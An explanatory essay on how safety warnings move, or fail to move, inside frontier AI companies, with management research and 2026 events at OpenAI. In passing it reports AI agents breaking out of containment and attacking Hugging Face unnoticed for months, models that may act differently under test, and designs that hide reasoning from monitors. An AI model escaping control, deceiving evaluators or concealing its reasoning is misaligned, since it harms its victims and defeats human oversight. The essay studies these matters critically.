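# Organisational culture and the sharing of safety warnings inside AI developers

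## How a safety warning travels through an AI company

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts five companies in this group: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. People who work at these companies test and use new models before anyone else can, so they are often the first to find out that a model can carry out a cyberattack, or that a safeguard everyone relied on doesn't work.

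Someone gives a safety warning when they tell others that something the company is doing or building may cause serious harm, and expect them to act on it. Some warnings lead to a delayed launch or a repaired safeguard, and others get no further than a chat message. The difference may depend partly on organisational culture, meaning the assumptions and habits that members share, and partly on other factors such as deadlines, contracts, competitors and the law.

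### Who handles danger

Research teams design and train the models, and product teams turn them into services such as chatbots and coding tools. Security teams keep intruders out and, increasingly, contain the models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cut its frontier training off from the live internet after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, and design safeguards.

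Where a company places its safety teams affects how warnings travel. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had spread the work across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, but confirmed that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) presents the case for each arrangement. Warnings filed with a central team can go unheeded, while specialists spread among the engineers are closer to the models but may leave nobody with a view of all the risks.

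Executives, internal committees and the board sit above these teams. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee judges how capable the model is and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leaders also appoint the committee's members to one-year terms and can make decisions without the committee, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

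OpenAI's board can reverse such a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. Outsiders aren't sure how well this oversight works. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, which would include the power to halt a release.

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer shared the main decisions with the chief executive, and staff could report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. Complaints about the officer's own conduct went to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, also received the main risk reports. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on outside review of its risk reports. In February 2026 the company widened its reporting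 channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about a possible breach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3 of the policy requires approval from both the board and the trust in one special case, when the company justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk the company adds to what other developers' models already pose.

Outside evaluators are specialists who test a model or its safeguards for the company. Their involvement is often optional. In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI wrote only that it "may" seek outside input.

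Older industries have a simpler template for this. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends one named person responsible for each risk, a board that oversees the executives, and auditors insulated from peer pressure. When Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, auditors were the most obvious gap. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as a source of advice but only 50% as a check on management, which seems about right because management appoints the group and can bypass it.

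### The five steps

A warning makes a difference only if people complete five steps. Some of the examples below are recorded failures, and others are gaps in a company's written policy that could cause a warning to be lost.

1. **Someone notices the problem.** By TNW's account, the breakout that ended in the attack on Hugging Face ran for months before anyone caught it.
2. **Someone interprets it as a danger.** xAI's draft safety framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its final version of August 2025 dropped them. The company's Grok 4 model scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, as Stelling and colleagues note. The same score would have counted as a danger sign under the draft and had no fixed meaning under the final text.
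3. **Someone tells another person.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns and links to a separate policy on how to do it, but the framework itself contains no promise against retaliation. A researcher worried about their job might read it and keep quiet.
4. **Someone carries the warning to a person who can decide.** Amazon has committed its testers to tell senior leaders about any result above the company's critical threshold. A worrying result just below the threshold has no guaranteed route upward.
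5. **The decision-maker acts, or the company tells outsiders.** xAI had promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

OpenAI has tried to shorten this path for one kind of warning. Automated monitors now watch its models during training and testing, and alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries go straight to the safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these teams should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

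The arrangement covers only what a model does while the monitors are running. An employee who thinks the test environment has a design flaw, or that a launch date is too early, still has to find someone who will listen. OpenAI counts "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, complaints from users and calls from regulators or the press. Staff then assess how severe the incident is and use their judgement to decide which teams to notify.

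### An invented calculation

Some made-up numbers show how quickly the losses mount. Suppose a warning is correct, and that each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time. The chance of completing all five is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

and only about a third of correct warnings get through, even though every step works most of the time. Making one step perfect raises the total only to 41%. To get nine warnings in ten through, a company would need a success rate of about 98% at every step. The 80% is an illustration and not an estimate of any real company's rate.

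Multiplying the probabilities assumes that clearing one step doesn't change a warning's chance of clearing the next. That is probably wrong. A chief executive who punishes bad news makes employees slower to speak and managers slower to pass warnings on, and also makes the final decision. Some warnings also have a better chance than others at every step. A broken login system is easy to see, mention and fix, while a vague worry about a product due out next week is hard to recognise, raise and act on.

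If half of all warnings are easy and always get through, and the other half have a 60% chance at each step, the average chance per step is still 80%. Overall, 54% of warnings now get through, which looks like an improvement, but that total includes every easy warning and only 8% of the hard ones. A company could therefore have a respectable overall record and still miss nearly all the warnings it would rather not hear.

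The calculation also assumes that only one person pursues each problem. If two people do so separately, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 33% to about 55%, again assuming independence. The calculation ignores false alarms as well, which a company has good reason to stop at the interpreting step. A company that halted work at every worry would finish very little, so a warning that leads to no action isn't by itself evidence of a bad culture.

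### Why written policy and practice differ

Most of what outsiders can see of an AI company is its paperwork. The psychologist Edgar Schein spent much of his career studying how far paperwork can be trusted as a guide to conduct. His article *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while learning to cope with its problems. These assumptions have worked well enough that members teach them to newcomers as simply how things are.

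Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided culture into three levels. The first is visible practices, which he called artifacts, such as office layout, dress, organisation charts and published lists of values. At an AI company, these would include the safety framework and the reporting hotline. The second is stated values, which are what members say they care about, such as putting safety before speed. The third and deepest is unstated assumptions, which people take so much for granted that anyone who questions them seems foolish or foreign.

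An organisation's assumptions begin as somebody's proposals. In Schein's example, sales fall at a young firm and a manager suggests more advertising. The others treat this as her opinion. If it works, and keeps working, they forget that they ever doubted it and come to treat "advertising is good" as a fact. In the same way, a frontier developer could come to assume that launching on schedule is safe. Each launch that goes well seems to confirm this, and after enough of them the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a delay.

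Practice departs from policy when a company rewards something other than what it praises. Hewlett-Packard was famous for a creed of teamwork and consensus, yet engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. This could happen without anyone lying, because the creed described an aspiration, while employees learned from promotions what the company rewarded.

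In another of Schein's cases, a boss proposes a plan that a subordinate can see will fail. The subordinate comes from a tradition in which one never embarrasses a superior, so he says nothing, or even encourages the boss to go ahead. When the plan fails, the boss asks the subordinate what he would have done differently. An honest answer would still embarrass the boss, so the subordinate blames bad luck, and the boss concludes that the subordinate doesn't care about results. A written rule inviting everyone to speak up would change little, because it wouldn't occur to the subordinate that the rule applied to this situation.

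A large company has several cultures at once. Schein observed that engineers, scientists and managers each bring assumptions from their occupation, and that these can conflict. A warning that starts in a security team and ends with a product executive has to pass between at least two of these cultures. By his account, young organisations and those that keep losing senior people tend to have weak shared cultures. TNW cites a count of twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, so the habits of particular teams there may matter more than any company-wide culture.

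Schein's theory should make outsiders cautious about judging a company's culture, whether favourably or unfavourably. He thought it especially dangerous to infer assumptions from visible practices alone, because observers project their own feelings onto what they see. He recommended that an insider and an outsider work out the assumptions together. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scores have a similar limit because they measure documents. A company may have good habits but little paperwork, or a good policy that it ignores. A weakness of Schein's theory is that a critic can explain almost any lapse, after the fact, by an assumption that nobody voiced.

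### The origin of "safety culture"

The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl disaster. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy's account of the accident, nobody had warned the organisation running the plant that its type of reactor was extremely hazardous at low power. Nobody had written certain vital rules either, and the operators put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state.

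Five years later, the group defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It is the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. A plant's safety policy should make clear that safety comes before production targets and project schedules when they conflict. Large organisations should also have independent internal units that monitor safety and report to senior managers.

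The group added that good practices aren't enough if people carry them out mechanically. It expected every manager who read the report to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

*What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body RSSB, notes that safety culture has no universal definition and quotes several, one of which is just "the way we do things around here". For AI companies, it is more useful to define it narrowly, as the shared assumptions and practices that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals.

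### Four competing accounts

People who have thought about warnings inside AI companies disagree about where the trouble lies, and whether there is much trouble at all.

- Employees stay silent because they think speaking up is dangerous or useless, and they speak more freely in teams with psychological safety, the shared belief that raising a problem won't bring punishment or humiliation.
- Leaders defend themselves against challenge, so that even a warning someone voices teaches the company nothing, a pattern that the sociologist Ron Westrum built into his typology of how organisations treat information.
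- Speed, secrecy and fear of liability come from outside the company and outweigh caution, even where staff speak and leaders listen.
- The companies answer that their reporting channels, committees and staged releases work, and they point to the training runs and launches they have paused.

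## The view that employees stay silent

Some people think safety warnings get lost because employees never give them to executives, who then can't act on them. An employee who raises a problem risks their reputation, some friendships and perhaps their job, while the benefit of preventing an accident goes mostly to other people. Keeping quiet can therefore be sensible for each employee even when it is terrible for the company. Researchers use the term "voice" for telling someone with the power to act about a problem at work.

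### Fear and futility

In *Organizational silence*, the management scholars Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems. They wanted to explain why whole workforces stay silent, more than why individuals do. They used the term "organisational silence" for a shared habit of withholding concerns because people think speaking up is dangerous or useless.

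Employees who stay silent because they fear punishment need a different remedy from those who think speaking up is useless. A company can reassure frightened employees by promising not to punish them and then keeping that promise. Employees who think nobody will listen have little use for protection, and will probably start speaking up only after they see managers act on what a colleague said.

*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter version of the argument, traces employees' silence back to managers. Most people dislike criticism, and managers find it especially threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many also assume, without saying so, that staff put their own interests first, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. So they stop asking for opinions and get irritated when they hear one. Employees notice and stop speaking up, and the managers mistake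 their silence for agreement.

Morrison and Milliken expected silence to develop most easily in competitive industries with shrinking resources, and under top teams that have stayed together for years. OpenAI fits this description rather poorly, because although it competes hard, it has been expanding and its senior people keep leaving. The theory would predict more silence at an old manufacturer in decline than at OpenAI.

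Employees can stay silent even without a bad manager. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and rarely test. They began by interviewing people at a large corporation, 190 of them according to Larsen's *In the Presence of Power* and more than 230 according to Edmondson's own account in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. They then used surveys and found that people elsewhere held the same beliefs, and that the beliefs helped to predict who stays silent.

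Larsen lists five of these beliefs:

- The boss devised the current procedure and will take any suggestion as personal criticism.
- Nobody should speak without solid data and a complete solution.
- Speaking in front of the boss's superiors is insubordinate.
- Speaking in front of people from outside the group embarrasses the boss.
- Speaking up damages careers.

Employees at the corporation even held back ideas for improving a work process, which no boss had an obvious reason to resent. Some of them weren't afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, wrote that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". An employee who feels that way never considers the company's policy on retaliation.

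The belief about solid data probably does the most harm at an AI company. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test may need weeks of experiments to show it, and the company may have released the model by then. Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, report that employees are less likely to speak up about ambiguous threats, meaning complex and unprecedented ones. Such threats overload people, who then rely on their leaders to decide. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are ambiguous in this way.

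### What employees told interviewers

The best-known figures on silence come from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), a small study based on interviews with 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. The researchers recruited them through part-time business classes at a large urban university and offered a raffle for a restaurant voucher. Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes. The interviewers asked whether people felt comfortable raising problems with their bosses, then asked for specific occasions when they hadn't.

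Of the 40 interviewees, 34 (85%) remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they were not. Most of the rest could talk about a particular task or project but not about wider problems in the organisation. The most common subject people felt unable to raise was the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by faults in how the organisation worked (35%). Ethics and fairness came up in 20% of the interviews.

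People gave several reasons each, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Too little experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Damage to working relationships | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
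| Harm to somebody else | 20% |
| An unsupportive immediate boss | 20% |

Twelve people mentioned labels and nine mentioned retaliation, a difference too small to make much of the order. But most of the interviewees never mentioned punishment, which is what a promise of non-retaliation covers. They worried more about becoming someone whom colleagues avoid. Milliken and colleagues thought the consequences could reinforce each other, as when a "troublemaker" loses credibility, then gets left out of discussions, then finds the job harder to do.

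The 85% is the share of interviewees who had kept quiet at least once in jobs they had held for four years on average. It doesn't measure the share of problems that go unreported, because someone who raised twenty concerns and kept quiet about one would count as silent. None of the interviewees had to decide whether to report a danger to the public.

Their answers about their colleagues may matter more for AI. Of the 34 employees who had kept quiet, 26 thought that others knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. When a second employee notices a danger, the chance of a warning rises much less if each is waiting for the other to show that it is safe to talk.

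### Teams, hospitals and the trouble with counting reports

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) measured psychological safety at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, who rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". Members also rated how much their team sought feedback, discussed errors and asked for help. Two or three managers outside each team gave their own ratings.

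When team members rated these learning habits, psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams. People who like their team may rate it highly on everything, so the outside managers' ratings are better evidence. In those ratings, psychological safety still accounted for 35% of the variation. Edmondson then added three other explanations to the analysis: the leader's coaching, the company's support for the team, and the team's confidence in its own ability. Only psychological safety remained statistically significant.

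Teams in the same company differed widely. Members of a team that stained furniture had once answered a complaint about drips by looking for faults in the complainer's own work. By the time Edmondson visited, they said thank you and removed the drips. A publications team scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while two others of similar design scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the publications team said the leader didn't want to know when things went badly, according to Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a practitioners' summary. Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so she couldn't show whether feeling safe leads a team to handle its mistakes well or results from it.

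Her earlier study of drug errors in hospitals (1996) has a stranger result and is more useful for judging AI companies. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals over six months, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson had expected well-led units to make fewer mistakes, but units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

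She concluded that staff in those units were more willing to report, and several findings support her. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light through voluntary reports, but it fell to 0.31 and was no longer significant for errors that the investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Drug reactions that involved no human error showed no such pattern, which is some evidence against the idea that the well-led units just had sicker patients.

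Eight units is a tiny sample, and Edmondson accepted that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors people found. Still, the number of reports is the number of real problems multiplied by the share that somebody reports. If a company has 50 serious problems and its staff report 60% of them, it logs 30 reports. If a rival has 100 and its staff report 10%, it logs only 10. A board that rewarded low numbers would reward the more dangerous company and teach both workforces to report less.

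The hospital investigators partly avoided this problem by reading the charts themselves. An AI company could compare employees' reports with what its automated monitors find. If monitors caught 50 breaches in a year and staff had already reported 10 of them, the reporting rate for that sort of breach would be roughly 20%, regardless of the total number of breaches. This method works only for problems a monitor can detect.

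Edmondson also told Harvard Magazine, in *Secret Errors Kill*, that the effect was specific to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. If AI companies are similar, OpenAI may silence staff in some teams and encourage debate in others.

### OpenAI in 2024

The first public evidence of enforced silence at a frontier developer concerned former employees. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future.

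Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

A month before Piper's report, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew what information it meant. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, and only his side is public in any detail. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also said that the leak was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the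 board.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

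OpenAI staff had some reason to doubt the internal channels. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators who examined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Transformer mentions this in its account of the departures that followed.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report serious risks. Employees also seemed to talk more freely. In 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so, and OpenAI fired him a few months later.

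### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had been arguing for caution both inside and outside the company. Balesni and Korbak had helped lead a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive,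 and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He says he did so after removing company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He had also complained inside OpenAI that METR might not get enough access. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety can catch up.

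On 1 September the news site The Information published details of Astra, OpenAI's latest model, and reported that a new technique made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

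The company publicly cited violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to the researchers, the private reasons differed from person to person.

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he added: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes that OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about monitoring.
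- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking intellectual property. He denies it. He and Korbak both say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. According to her, she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't a problem.

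The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they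 acted "within the working norms of the time". They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. They didn't describe the breach, because they generally keep employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's report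 appears on KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or whether the investigators found the source of the leak. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked about much of this on 29 October. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and gave the company until 13 November to answer.

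On the public record, retaliation and a real breach are both plausible. The researchers have given specific accounts, while the company has given almost none. Three outspoken people losing their jobs at the same hour looks bad, but a single leak investigation could also explain it. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as half hoping for a less sinister explanation, that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

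### How a justified dismissal can still silence people

Even if OpenAI is right that each of the three broke a serious rule, their former colleagues can't see that. They know only that three people who argued loudly for safety and talked to auditors no longer work there, and they have to guess why. Morrison and Milliken describe the same process with a smaller event. An employee disagrees with management and then misses a promotion, and colleagues infer that one caused the other. The story spreads, and soon everybody believes that dissent hurts their chances of promotion, whether or not it did in that case.

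The effect is larger when the reason given for a firing is vague. If OpenAI had told its staff that it fired someone for sending a particular document to a particular outsider, employees would have learned not to send such documents. When the offence is "handling sensitive information", a cautious employee has to avoid anything similar, including conversations with METR that the company may want. The three researchers asked for clear rules, which would remedy this, and OpenAI could adopt them without conceding anything about the firings.

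Explanations can harm the company too. The AI newsletter writer thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to keep quiet. He also points out that Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action got him fired, and that this made OpenAI look worse.

The evidence that the 2026 firings have silenced anyone is weaker than most commentators assume. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the firings at all, which could be because of fear or ordinary legal advice.

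### Are AI employees really silent?

The obvious objection to this view is that people at AI companies seem to talk often about the dangers of AI. While working at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. An airline engineer would be unlikely to say something equivalent about the airline's planes and keep working there.

The best evidence that employees speak out is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that employees of several frontier developers published in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The published count started at 1,171 signatures. Wang later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. OpenAI's chief scientist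 signed by name, whereas the current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously.

But his signature also makes the petition a weak test of whether employees will tell their bosses something unwelcome, because those who signed were agreeing with their bosses. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, among the other signatories. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that both companies responded warmly.

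The open letter's request was also mild. According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories called for preparing mechanisms for future coordination and did not demand a change of pace now. One Google employee signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Signatories didn't have to say that a particular model wasn't ready or that a particular manager had cut corners.

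Milliken and colleagues found that their interviewees were more at ease talking about their own tasks than about the organisation at large. The pattern may be reversed at an AI company, where saying that the technology could end the world is respectable and may be easier than saying that a colleague's safety test is no good. If so, a workforce could be known for being outspoken and still fail to raise the warnings that matter most to a launch decision. That is a guess, but a survey could test it by asking employees how comfortable they are raising specific concerns, rather than speaking up in general.

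### Leaving instead of warning

Some employees protest by resigning. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and so gives complaints time to work. Exit can strengthen voice, since managers take complaints more seriously from someone who might leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first and the organisation loses its best critics.

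OpenAI's history has examples of both effects. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, about 95% of the staff signed a letter that demanded the directors bring him back and resign, and threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They got their way within days. Transformer notes that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who helped lead the team working on controlling superhuman AI, appear not to have signed. A threat to leave is powerful when nearly everyone makes it, but a handful of safety researchers can't make one on that scale.

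Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. He had been disagreeing with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time". Because he spoke up first and left when that failed, his case supports the view that speaking up is futile much better than the view that employees stay silent. Transformer counted eight people known for safety concerns who had recently left. OpenAI then shut down Leike's team and spread its work across the company.

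Others may give no warning at all. Milliken and colleagues quote a woman at an internet consulting firm who said that everybody knew about a problem but nobody spoke up, and that a lot of people quit because they thought speaking up would make no difference. They also cite research in Hirschman's tradition which found that dissatisfied employees often don't speak up. AI researchers can usually find another job easily, so by Hirschman's argument many of the most worried would leave.

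A public resignation can reach more people than an internal memo. After METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a viral warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. The Wall Street Journal reports that industry leaders expressed support for pacing after his resignation. But Amodei had already signed the petition in July, and Altman had said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down, so it isn't clear how much Coxon changed.

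Leaving is a poor substitute for warning from inside, because someone who has left can speak about a company's general direction but can't see next month's test results. Each departure also removes a person who might have recognised the next problem. Dismissals have the same effects, which is one reason the October firings matter, whoever was at fault.

The view that employees stay silent is hardest to reconcile with a case in which employees stayed at the company and spoke up. The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

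## The view that leaders resist challenge and others learn from them

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face break-in had noticed a problem and reported it to people who could have fixed it. Some writers on organisations think most warnings fail at about this point, after they have reached leaders. In their view, leaders deflect the warnings, often without meaning to suppress anything, and everyone who sees this learns how the company treats bad news.

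If this view is right, employees stay silent partly because leaders resist challenge. An employee who thinks speaking up is useless may have learned this by watching a colleague try and fail. Hotlines and promises of protection would then produce more warnings without changing what leaders do with them.

### Argyris and defensive routines

The management theorist Chris Argyris described one such failure in *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977). A large corporation dropped a product, which he called Product X, after losing more than $100 million on it. At least five people, three plant managers and two people in marketing, had known six years earlier that it was failing. They tried to fix the problems, then sent memos to their superiors. Middle managers knew that top management had enthusiastically backed the product, so they toned down the memos and passed on the bad news a little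 at a time.

Nobody in the story hid the truth outright. The middle managers could tell themselves they were checking the facts and sparing their bosses a false alarm. Argyris called such habits defensive routines, which protect people from embarrassment or threat and so stop the organisation from learning why it made mistakes.

He thought these routines last because people can't talk about them. For example, an executive might tell staff to raise any safety concern but also say that the launch date won't move. Staff can see that the two messages conflict, but pointing it out would embarrass the executive, so they act as if the messages are consistent. Soon they can't mention that the subject is off limits either.

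Argyris also distinguished between correcting an error, which he called single-loop learning, and questioning the assumption behind it, which he called double-loop learning. In his example, a thermostat that turns the heating on whenever a room falls below 68°F performs single-loop learning. Asking whether 68°F is the right setting would be double-loop learning. Defensive routines mostly don't interfere with single-loop learning, because fixing a fault causes little embarrassment. They obstruct double-loop learning when the faulty assumption belongs to somebody powerful.

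Two faults in ChatGPT's Mac app illustrate the distinction. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 an engineer found the app storing users' conversations in plain text, which hackers could easily read. OpenAI then encrypted the files. In September 2026 the company repaired a different flaw in the app, which let an attacker access a user's whole conversation history, according to Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Each repair corrected an error. Double-loop learning would have meant asking, after the first one, whether OpenAI was releasing apps that hold private material with too little testing, though the two flaws don't prove that nobody at the company asked this.

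### Why success can make people defensive

Argyris thought highly successful professionals were especially bad at double-loop learning. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991), he drew on about fifteen years of studying management consultants, many of them from the best business schools. The consultants were enthusiastic about improvements that concerned other people, but when he asked them to examine their own part in a project that had gone badly, they blamed unclear goals, unfair managers and stupid clients.

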